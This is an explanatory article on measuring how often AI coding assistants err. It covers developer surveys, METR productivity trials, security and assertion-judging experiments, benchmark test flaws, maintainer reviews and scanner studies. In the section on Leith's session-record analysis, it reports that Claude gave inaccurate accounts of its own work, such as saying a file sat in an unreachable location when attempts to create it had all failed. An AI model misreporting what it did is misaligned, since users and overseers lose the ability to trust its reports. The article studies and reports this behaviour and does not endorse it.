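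Many Stack Overflow users may be unusually aware of AI's mistakes. About 35% of respondents in 2025 said that at least some of their visits to the site resulted from problems with AI. A developer whose chatbot always gives working code has less reason to visit the site and is less likely to see the survey. That would make respondents more distrustful than developers in general, though the absence of people who avoid AI surveys because they are sick of the subject would have the opposite effect.

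Overall trust also depends on which countries the respondents come from. In India, 56% of respondents trusted AI tools in 2025, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. Indian developers made up about 7% of the sample. If they had made up 20%, with opinions in every country unchanged, overall trust would have been about 36% instead of 33%.

Some people also quit surveys partway through. The 2026 survey had 103 questions, up from 62 the year before, and fewer than half of its respondents answered the one about trust. Some of the rest may not have been shown the question, but others probably gave up before reaching it.

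Researchers can partly correct for who answers a survey by weighting the results. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, weighted the answers of 24,534 developers for its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) and still warns of possible bias. Weighting can correct the share of Indian developers in the results, for example, but it can't do much if those who answered are more interested in AI than those who didn't.

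### What surveys can reach

Despite these problems, surveys cover a lot of code that researchers can't inspect. Most companies keep their code private, while audits of AI-written code rely heavily on public projects. Rejected suggestions don't appear in any shared code base, so the developer who rejected one may be the only person who knows it was wrong.

Surveys also show what developers use AI for. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those developing with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well and 61% use it for debugging, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Developers are presumably better at spotting mistakes in familiar code, so their estimates of AI errors may be more accurate there than for code in a language they barely know.

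AI coding tools change quickly, and a short survey can capture recent changes. In April 2026, a smaller Stack Overflow poll found that 59% of respondents used AI agents, compared with 31% a year earlier. An audit of code from 2025 would cover a period when far fewer developers used agents.

A survey that keeps the same wording and recruitment can also show a trend, even when its estimates are too high or too low. A sample that is always somewhat too skeptical can still show a fall in trust, as Stack Overflow's probably did in 2025. This no longer works when the question changes, as Stack Overflow's did in 2026.

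A better question about errors would specify which suggestions to count and what counts as an error. For example, a survey could ask developers how many of the last ten suggestions they examined would have given a wrong result if used unchanged. Developers would type in a number, so their answers wouldn't be influenced by a list of ranges, and "wrong result" is less open to interpretation than "misleading". The answers would still depend on developers' memory and on the bugs they noticed, but they would give an error rate per suggestion.

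## How reliable developers' own impressions are

In the Hacker News thread about Qodo's report, from June 2025, three developers gave very different accounts of how often the same kind of tool was wrong. One guessed 10% for ChatGPT, another could hardly remember an error, and a third wrote that the rate was "much higher than 25%".

The second and third developers compared their experience with 25% as if it were an error rate, but it was the share of developers who estimated an error rate of one in five. The second also used a generous standard. They couldn't recall an error that "wasn't reasonable", and they counted mistakes based on incomplete information as reasonable. If a developer forgot to mention that prices already include tax and the AI wrote code that added it again, some developers would blame the AI and others would blame themselves.

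The third developer had complained earlier that suggestions are often full of "noise", which can include code that works. A few comments from people who chose to post aren't enough to measure how often AI is wrong, but they do show how differently people estimate it.

### Honest reasons to disagree

Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in error rates between kinds of work. One commenter agreed with the 10% figure for code copied from ChatGPT and for agents working in new projects, but saw far more errors with specific libraries and in established code bases. They found AI nearly useless for KQL, a query language used in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and suspected that such specialized languages have too little training data. In an old code base, the right answer may also depend on decisions that nobody wrote down. Developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025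 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reported that AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project.

Developers using the same tool can see very different error rates just because they do different work. Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time in new projects and 30% of the time in old ones. A developer who gets 80% of her suggestions in new projects will see an error rate of 10% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%), while a colleague with the opposite mix will see 25%. Both could report their experience accurately and still disagree, and chance can widen the gap.

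Developers also use different models and prompts. The developer who said 10% recalled another model, probably Microsoft's small Phi-2, that started badly and then switched to a different task and programming language halfway through. Another commenter sends personal coding rules with every request, and said that all but the weakest models then write code much like the commenter's own. If the first answer is wrong, this developer rewrites the prompt and starts again. Someone who works this way may blame the prompt for a bad answer and never count it as an AI error.

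Suggested code can also work but not suit the program it was written for. One commenter had asked a junior developer to group database operations so that the program would need fewer of them. The junior came back with an AI-written service, a background worker, several hundred lines in the main file and suites of tests. The commenter called the work robust and high-quality but rejected it, and did the same job with two new functions and one extra field. The junior developer might have remembered the suggestion as a success, and it would probably have passed a test suite.

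### Judging a frequency from memory

Even a developer with a clear definition of an error has to estimate how often errors happened. In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. Afterwards, 80 of the 99 listeners wrongly thought the sex with the more famous names had more names on the list.

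Memorable failures should raise a developer's estimate of how often AI suggestions are wrong, and forgettable ones should lower it. For example, a developer may hardly remember an invented function that took ten seconds to fix. A developer who remembers few errors may conclude that they are rare, when they could equally have been quick to fix.

Turning the impression into a percentage adds a different distortion. In *Bias and Ignorance in Demographic Perception*, David Landy, Brian Guay and Tyler Marghetis (2018) studied people's estimates of population shares, such as the share of immigrants in a country. People tend to overstate small proportions and understate large ones. The researchers attributed much of this to a general tendency to shift estimates of proportions towards a middling value when unsure, and less to false beliefs about particular groups.

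Their model works with odds. If a share is *p*, its odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), so a share of 20% has odds of 0.25. With a middling value of 50%, the model reduces to

estimated odds = (true odds)^γ,

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ means a stronger pull towards the middle. The table uses γ = 0.6, chosen here only to show the pattern.

| Share of suggestions the developer found faulty | Resulting self-estimate |
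|---|---|
| 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 80% | 70% |

With these settings, a developer who noticed a fault in one suggestion out of ten would answer "about one in five". If she had also missed half the faulty suggestions, the true rate would be 20%, and her answer would be nearly right because her overestimate would offset the faults she missed.

It is uncertain how strongly this pull towards the middle affects developers' estimates of how often code suggestions are wrong. People guessing the number of immigrants in a country have met only a tiny fraction of the population, while a developer has at least looked at most of the suggestions. But she hasn't kept a count, so her estimate is probably still pulled somewhat towards the middle. This would raise the estimates of developers who rarely see errors and lower those of developers who see them most of the time.

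### What developers believed about their speed

A direct test of developers' estimates would compare the error rate they report with the errors counted in the suggestions they saw. The best-known comparison of developers' beliefs with measurements is about speed instead. It comes from a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

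Before the study, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. At these rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developers would believe it had taken 48.

The developers timed their own tasks and logged longer times with AI, yet they still came away thinking that it had saved them time. The slowdown was hard for them to notice because they did each task only once, either with or without AI, and the tasks varied in length. An error rate may be just as hard to notice from one suggestion to the next, so a developer who wants to know how often her AI suggestions are wrong would do better to keep a tally than to rely on her impression.

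The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. But they were wrong about how AI would affect those times.

One possible reason developers overestimate how much time AI saves them is that they mistake less effort for less time. Some of METR's developers said that working with AI took less effort. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) recorded students' brain activity and eye movements while they programmed, and saw signs of lower mental engagement when the students used AI. Neither study tested this explanation.

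METR's result is limited to early-2025 tools and developers who knew their large, mature projects very well, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The trial measured time, not errors. A developer may misjudge her speed and still have a good idea of how often the code crashes, because crashes are easier to notice than lost time.

### The follow-up and its missing developers

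METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that the trial's data were an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. In the raw estimates, AI cut completion times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

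The main problem for METR (2026) was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while they waited.

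If the missing developers and tasks were the ones that gained most from AI, the raw figures understate the speedup. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. Developers who said AI made them faster may therefore have been right by then, but this trial can't show how much faster they were.

Developers can also underestimate how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier trial by Peng and colleagues, developers wrote a basic web server, and those with Copilot finished 56% faster. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the participants put the gain at only about 35%. The task was small and self-contained, unlike work on a million lines of familiar code. Because the errors in the two trials ran in opposite directions, it is hard to correct developers' impressions by subtracting a fixed amount.

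The same person can also give inconsistent estimates when asked in different ways. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked several questions about how much more valuable AI had made their work. Two of the questions should have produced about the same figure, but the answers differed noticeably. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have lowered their estimates in response to the earlier findings, perhaps too far, but their work also differs from the other respondents'.

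In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 48.4% of the developers surveyed said AI tools had improved the quality of their code, and 9.7% said the tools had made it worse. Activity logs showed no trend in how often AI users debugged, while debugging fell over time among developers who didn't use AI. These logs neither confirm nor rule out the reported improvement, because more debugging can mean more bugs or more care. One participant described being "more paranoid" about anything AI had written.

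### Confidence in faulty code

Security experiments come closer still, because they compare what developers believe about their code with the faults it contains. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, short programming tasks such as encrypting a message or adding a record to a database. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, and 14 worked without one.

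The AI group wrote fewer secure solutions than the control group on four of the five tasks analyzed. On the database task, 36% of the AI group wrote code that would let an attacker run commands, compared with 7% of the control group. Yet on every task, the AI group rated its answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated its own. Within the AI group, people who wrote insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure answers did.

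Testing the code didn't always help. One participant worked out from an error message that a line was missing, added it, wrote tests and submitted the answer when they passed. The code worked but was insecure, which the tests hadn't checked for.

The experiment used Codex, which is long obsolete, and its groups were small. On the message-signing task, the 3% and 21% who gave secure answers were one person out of 33 and three out of 14. The results are now better evidence about developers than about tools, and a newer experiment with professionals found a similar problem. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers complete two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but didn't make it significantly more secure. Many participants didn't recognize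 that their finished code was insecure, even though the researchers had told everyone that security would count.

Vulnerabilities are hard for developers to spot because insecure code can do everything its user asked. Developers aren't necessarily good at judging ordinary mistakes either, though these should be easier. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Participants saw short functions, each with an AI-written assertion (a line of code that checks whether a function's result is right), and had to decide whether the assertion described the function correctly.

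Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. The gap was widest for a function that returns the elements two lists share, without repeats, where 92% of participants accepted the correct assertion and 10% spotted the incorrect one. The incorrect assertion looks plausible, but it fails if the first list contains a shared element twice. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function rightly returns a single 1, while the assertion requires two.

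The programmers' average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether they were right or wrong, so in this experiment confidence was almost no guide to accuracy. Psychologists call the match between confidence and accuracy "calibration". *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) explains that a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgments is right about 70% of the time.

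Response time was a slightly better clue to whether participants were right. Those who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who wrongly accepted one. Adding a written explanation of the assertion didn't improve accuracy overall. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion checked raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25, compared with no explanation, without making people more accurate. This matters for chat answers and agents because they usually include explanations of their code.

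An assertion is much shorter than most suggestions, and at work a developer could run the code, so the 49% is not a detection rate for AI code in general. Experiments with whole programs and pull requests measure that more directly. But the experiment does show a problem with self-estimates, because participants missed half the faulty items and rejected a quarter of the sound ones, and could not have told from how they felt that they were making these mistakes.

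### Whether experience helps

Developers who use AI every day might reasonably object that they have learned where it fails. One commenter in the Qodo thread uses it only for tasks they could do themselves, because they can find and fix the bugs in those. The commenter who avoided AI for KQL had also learned something specific and useful. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), engineers interviewed at two points in time described similar habits, such as treating output skeptically and steering the tool.

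Some experimental evidence supports them. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, participants with security experience copied 9% of the AI's outputs on the encryption task, compared with 22% for the others. The figures were 7% and 25% on the database task, but differed little on the other three tasks. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to build part of a website, with or without Google's Gemini. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, while access to Gemini made no significant difference.

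However, writing better code is a different skill from judging the AI's code, and the evidence on judgment is less encouraging. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programming experience, knowledge of Python or use of AI predicted who judged the assertions correctly. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), most of the 14 participants said they didn't fully trust AI with security, but none mentioned security in their first prompts and only two caught security problems without a hint. These results were similar across experience levels, though a study of 14 people could detect only a large difference.

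In its first trial, METR also saw no obvious learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours with the Cursor editor, and developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the rest. Several hundred hours of practice might have made a difference. Impressions don't seem to vary much with general programming experience, at least in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), where respondents at every level gave AI code similar, mixed ratings and agreed that it may look correct while hiding deeper problems.

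The two sides may be describing different skills. Learning where a tool fails requires feedback, and developers get plenty of it when code crashes, calls a function that doesn't exist or breaks a test, so an experienced user could become very good at predicting those failures. But developers learn nothing from accepting a subtle bug that surfaces months later in a colleague's part of the program. Experience should therefore improve a developer's sense of which tasks are risky sooner than it improves her estimate of the overall error rate, so "it gets worse with this library" is probably a more reliable report than "it's wrong 10% of the time".

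Skill in using a model can also change the error rate a developer sees. A developer who stops asking for KQL queries will see fewer errors from the same model, and her lower estimate may be accurate for the work she still gives it. A colleague who starts using the model for KQL on her recommendation could see a higher error rate than she does.

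## Error rates found by running the code

Researchers can measure error rates without relying on what developers notice. They give an AI model a set of programming tasks, run the code it writes against tests and count the failures.

### How test-based measurement works

A fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them is a benchmark. One of the best known for coding is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects (projects whose code anyone can read). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure:

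1. Each task starts from a problem that somebody reported in a real project and that a developer later fixed.
2. The model gets the problem report and the code from before the fix. It doesn't see the tests.
3. The model writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.
4. A grading program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is gone. The other set passed before and should still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything else the tests cover.
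5. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

A model that solves 400 of the 500 tasks has a failure rate of 20% per task.

Whether code counts as wrong depends on the inputs used to test it. In one task from METR's *Research Update* (2025), an AI agent had to write a function that cuts a section out of a text by counting the characters a reader would see. A family emoji looks like one character, but a computer stores it as several joined together. The 26 tests include emoji, Hindi and Chinese text, and positions counted from the end, so a simpler function could work perfectly on English text and still fail.

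### A failed task is not one faulty suggestion

Suppose a task needs ten pieces of code, and a model gets each piece right 98% of the time, independently of the others. All ten are right in 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of cases, so the model fails about 18% of such tasks even though only 2% of the pieces are wrong.

In SWE-bench Verified, nobody corrects the model as it works, so one early misunderstanding can make all the later code wrong. A developer who received the same code piece by piece would step in after the first bad piece.

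Other differences make benchmark tasks easier than daily work. METR chose tasks with plenty of developer-written tests, and warned that such tasks may be more clearly described than most. At work, a developer may type half a sentence and expect the tool to guess the rest. Because some differences make benchmark tasks harder than daily work and others make them easier, nobody can simply convert a failure rate per task into an error rate per suggestion.

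### The same code with more tests

In 2021 OpenAI published HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions. Its Codex model solved 29% of them on the first attempt, and two years later GPT-4 solved 88%. But HumanEval had fewer than ten tests per function on average, so wrong code could pass.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a tool, EvalPlus, to find such code. They had ChatGPT write unusual inputs for each function, altered those inputs automatically to get many more, and compared the code's outputs with those of a correct solution. Their enlarged version of HumanEval had about 80 times as many tests as the original.

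GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. That means its failures doubled, from 19 functions to 39, without any change to the code.

One of the functions should return the numbers that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's version sorted the shared numbers, then converted them to a Python set, which removes repeats but doesn't preserve order. The original tests passed because 2 and 3 happen to stay in order. When the shared numbers are 1, 6 and 8, the function returns 8, 1, 6. A developer who tried it once on two small lists would probably have accepted it.

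If the tests are correct, adding more can raise the measured failure rate of the same code but not lower it. A test-based rate is therefore a minimum for how often the code is wrong.

### Patches that pass the tests but not a review

Even thorough tests check only what the code does. Maintainers, who run an open-source project and decide what to merge, also care whether the next person can understand the code.

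In 2025, METR gave 18 tasks from two large projects to an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year. The agent's code passed the tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand, and none was ready to merge.

Four of those 15 pull requests had passed all the tests. Only one of the four had a fault in its core logic, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had gaps in their documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get these four ready to merge, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original developers to do the tasks from scratch. Most of the code that passed the tests was therefore unfinished rather than wrong, but METR's own staff made these judgments, and four pull requests is a very small sample.

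METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reported a larger comparison. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Five models wrote the code, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower in maintainer review than on the tests.

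Maintainers refused some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which anyone would count as an error. They refused others for being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. The newer models had more patches refused only for quality, so the refusal of half the patches doesn't mean that half were wrong. The models also didn't get the chance to respond to comments that human contributors normally get.

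The change from "none mergeable" in 2025 to "about half" in 2026 does not necessarily show progress, because the two comparisons used very different tasks. The human-written solutions averaged over 500 changed lines in 2025 and about 17 in 2026. The 2026 maintainers were also told to ignore missing tests, which were a problem in all four patches that passed in 2025.

### Tests that reject correct code

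Faulty tests can also make a failure rate too high. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests load a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a model that fixes the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another, the description covers one problem with a mathematical function, but the tests check fixes for three.

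These roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and faulty tests rather than faulty code may explain much of the remaining 19%.

METR found fewer cases of this kind. The maintainers in its study looked at failed patches for 27 tasks and would have accepted a patch for only one. But OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR's sample came from both weaker and stronger models. As models improve, they solve most of the sound tasks, so flawed tasks make up a growing share of their failures.

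The answers may also have been in a model's training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, presumably because they were trained on the projects' code. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. A model's failure rate on new work could therefore be higher than its benchmark score suggests.

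OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. It withdrew this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are also broken. Some have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The highest pass rate was 80.3%, so even if the model solved every sound task, about a tenth of all the tasks must have been broken but counted as solved.

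### Programs that don't compile or crash

Some errors show up without a carefully chosen test, because the program doesn't compile or it crashes. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, analyzed 86,726 failed programs that seven models had written for 1,651 programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. Of the failed programs, 52,669 didn't compile and 34,057 crashed during testing. An AI classifier sorted the errors by cause, and its labels exactly matched human labels in 81% to 91% of the cases checked, depending on the language and kind of error.

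| Language | Most common compilation error | Most common crash |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | Missing import (57%) | Out of bounds (60%) |
| C | Missing import (36%) | Out of bounds (51%) |
| Java | Mismatched types (43%) | Out of bounds (46%) |
| Rust | Mismatched types (43%) | Numeric overflow (44%) |

A missing import means the program uses part of a library without the line that loads it. A type mismatch occurs when the program combines incompatible kinds of values, such as an ordinary number and one stored in Java's special type for large numbers. An out-of-bounds error occurs when the program accesses a list entry that doesn't exist, such as the one at position −1. Numeric overflow occurs when a result is too large for the space the program set aside for it.

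The percentages are shares of the errors, so the 57% doesn't mean that 57% of C++ programs lacked an import. The researchers also left out programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, the errors a developer is most likely to miss.

The number of crashes depends heavily on the language. Overflow caused 44% of the crashes in Rust but only 4% to 5% in C, C++ and Java. Rust can check for overflow while a program runs and stop the program when it happens. In the other three languages, the calculation usually continues with a wrong number, so a developer might not notice the mistake.

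Nogueira and colleagues also told the models about their errors and let them try again. Of the programs with a missing import, only 12% then passed all the tests, 20% still had the same error, and 68% no longer had it but failed anyway. Errors that a compiler can detect often hid others that only the tests revealed.

The researchers conclude that even the largest models frequently make simple mistakes, but that doesn't describe the newest model they tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss:120b, very well. It had 102 C++ compilation errors, only one of them a missing import, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had 571, of which 532 were missing imports. If each model wrote five programs per problem, as the study's design implies, it wrote 8,255 in each language with the basic prompt. On that assumption, about 11% of Qwen2.5 14B's Java programs crashed, compared with 4% for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.6% for gpt-oss:120b.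 Unlike the agents that many developers now use, these models could not compile or test their code before submitting it.

### Errors that an agent fixes before the commit

Errors that an agent finds with its own tests and fixes don't appear in the project's commits, the saved sets of changes that make up its history. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) looked for these errors in the records of the work itself.

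The project was a 21,000-line tool for recovering message formats from Apple software. Anthropic's Claude wrote all the code and tests over several weeks, following 678 instructions from a user. Claude Code saves a record of each session, including every test run and its result. Leith searched these records for failed test runs followed by an edit and then a successful run of the same tests.

Some of these sequences were not mistakes, because Claude sometimes broke the code on purpose to check that a test would fail, and then restored it. An AI model therefore classified each sequence as a deliberate check or a real error, and a person reviewed every sequence it classified as an error.

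| Result of a code-writing event | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 90 | 85.7% |
| Error in a new test | 8 | 7.6% |
| Error in the code itself | 4 | 3.8% |
| Old test not updated after a correct change | 3 | 2.9% |
| Total | 105 | 100% |

Leith reports a total error rate of 14.3%, but in 11 of the 15 cases the tool's own code was fine. Claude corrected all 15 errors before committing, so a developer who looked only at the commits would have seen none of them.

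The 3.8% is a minimum because it includes only errors that the tests caught, and Claude had written the tests. If Claude got a message format wrong, it could make the same mistake in both the code and the test, and the test would pass. Independent tests might have caught more errors.

The figure is also based on four events, so the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.5% to 9.4% even if the 105 were a random sample of similar work. They weren't, because some records had been automatically deleted after 30 days. They also all came from one unusual project with one user and one family of models. There is no comparable figure for human programmers, because they rarely record the mistakes they fix before committing.

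Leith also had two AI models check what Claude told the user in the same project. Between 22% and 23% of its replies contained at least one wrong factual statement, explanation or diagnosis. For example, when the user couldn't find a file, Claude said it was in a separate part of the system that the user couldn't reach. In fact, the file had never existed, because every attempt to create it had failed.

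A developer on this project could therefore have justifiably reported an error rate of 4% if she counted only errors in the code, 14% if she included the tests, or 22% if she counted misleading replies. The 22% figure is close to the "one in five" from Qodo's survey, but probably by coincidence, since a reply can contain many statements and a suggestion may contain none.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

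Failure rates on fixed benchmarks have fallen quickly. According to METR, the best models solved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified in early 2025. By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%, according to OpenAI, so the failure rate fell from at least 48% to 19%. On SWE-Bench Pro, it fell from 77% to 20% in eight months. The exact figures are doubtful because models had already seen some solutions and some tests were faulty, but these problems can hardly explain the whole improvement.

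Late-2026 models probably fail very rarely on short functions when the request is clear. In 2023, GPT-4 failed 12% of HumanEval problems, or 24% with the extra tests, and models have improved a lot since. Recent evaluations focus on long tasks, where models still fail often enough for the results to tell them apart.

METR measures progress on long tasks with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in early 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues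 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models' abilities in areas relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it fails half the time, measured by how long they take a person. It has grown from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about twelve hours for Opus 4.6.

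Strong test results don't guarantee that an employer would accept the work either. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and the best two scored 65% on average. The next month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two strongest available, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks include graphic design and research planning, so the results are weak evidence about bugs, but they show a similar gap between passing tests and doing acceptable work.

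Qodo ran its survey in early 2025, when the best models failed about half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Even if respondents remembered their experience perfectly, the "one in five" figure would describe the tools of that time and older ones they had used. A late-2026 model should make far fewer errors on the same requests.

But developers change what they ask for. Suppose a newer tool halves the error rate on both short and long tasks, and a developer responds by giving it more long ones.

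| | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on short tasks | 10% | 5% |
| Error rate on long tasks | 50% | 25% |
| Share of tasks that are long | 25% | 70% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 19% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a developer could truthfully report almost no improvement from a tool that is twice as reliable. A benchmark would record the whole improvement because its tasks stay the same.

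Developers do seem to use stronger models this way. In Stack Overflow's polls, the use of agents, which typically take on bigger jobs than completing a line, nearly doubled in a year. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) advises saving Anthropic's strongest public model for difficult, complex or long tasks, since for most others it is hardly better than a cheaper one. This is one commentator's opinion, and nobody has measured how far the shift to harder work offsets the gains.

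The errors that remain may also be harder to notice. Between the easiest and hardest contest problems, missing imports fell from 39% to 26% of compilation errors, while out-of-bounds errors rose from 36% to 48% of crashes. Gao and colleagues describe a survey in which 34 practitioners and researchers found syntax errors the easiest to fix, and misunderstood requests and forgotten edge cases hard to diagnose. If newer models mostly stop making obvious mistakes, developers' estimates of the error rate could fall faster than the true rate, even though harder assignments push those estimates up.

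## Defects found by scanners and repository audits

Tests can measure an error rate only when someone knows what the code should do. Most code in public projects has no test suite that researchers could run at scale, so many researchers use scanners instead. Others track AI-written changes after they are merged and count how often developers fix or revert them.

Both methods cover far more code than benchmarks do, but neither measures how many suggestions were wrong, because scanners count warnings and follow-up studies count repairs.

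### What a scanner can and can't find

A scanner breaks code into its grammatical parts, such as names, conditions and function calls, and checks them against a list of rules. One rule in Pylint, a Python scanner, flags names that the program uses before giving them a value, a mistake that usually causes a crash. Another flags arguments (the inputs to a function) that the function never uses. More elaborate scanners also trace values through the program, for example from a web form to a database command.

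The rules apply to code in general, so they can't include what a particular customer asked for. Suppose a shop needs a function that takes a discount off a price, and an AI tool offers two versions.

| Suggested function | Right price? | Likely scanner result |
|---|---|---|
| `final_price(price, discount)` returns `price + discount` | No | No warning |
| `final_price(price, discount, customer)` returns `price - discount` | Yes | Warning: `customer` is never used |

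The first version breaks no rule, because it uses both arguments and programs often add numbers. The second gives the right price, so its warning is a false alarm if the question is whether the code works. The extra argument may also be there for a good reason, perhaps because the rest of the program passes the customer to every pricing function.

### Human and AI code under the same scanners

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared AI-written code with 507,044 functions that people had written for public projects, 285,249 of them in Python and the rest in Java. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder each wrote versions of the functions from the short descriptions of purpose that came with them. The researchers ran the scanners Pylint on the Python code and PMD on the Java code, after switching off the rules about formatting, naming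 and documentation.

The table gives the results for Python. The average function lengths used for the fourth column come from the study's successor, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026).

| Who wrote the Python code | Functions with a warning | Warnings per function | Warnings per 100 lines | Share of warnings about unused arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
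| People | 55% | 1.5 | 12 | 6% |
| ChatGPT | 39% | 0.6 | 10 | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 1.1 | 20 | 35% |
| Qwen | 62% | 2.0 | 28 | 37% |

More than 60% of the functions by DeepSeek and Qwen triggered at least one warning, compared with 55% of human-written functions. DeepSeek's code had fewer warnings per function than human code but more per line, because its functions were less than half as long.

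Unused arguments account for over a third of the warnings about DeepSeek's and Qwen's code, and the study's design may have contributed. Both models received a short description and the original function's first line, which lists its arguments, but not the rest of the project. They may therefore have been unable to tell what some arguments were for.

Most of the other common warnings were also minor. About 77% of Qwen's warnings were of five kinds: unused arguments, use of code marked as internal, reuse of a name from elsewhere in the file, an unneeded `else`, and an unneeded placeholder line. These don't normally mean that a function gives the wrong answer. Use of internal code alone made up 47% of the warnings in the human code, and Cotroneo and colleagues note that developers often do this on purpose.

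At most about 34% of DeepSeek's Python functions drew a warning that might point to a more serious problem. Four usually harmless kinds of warning make up about 222,000 of DeepSeek's 319,643 warnings, and the other 98,000 or so can affect no more than 98,000 functions. Many of those remaining warnings would be minor too.

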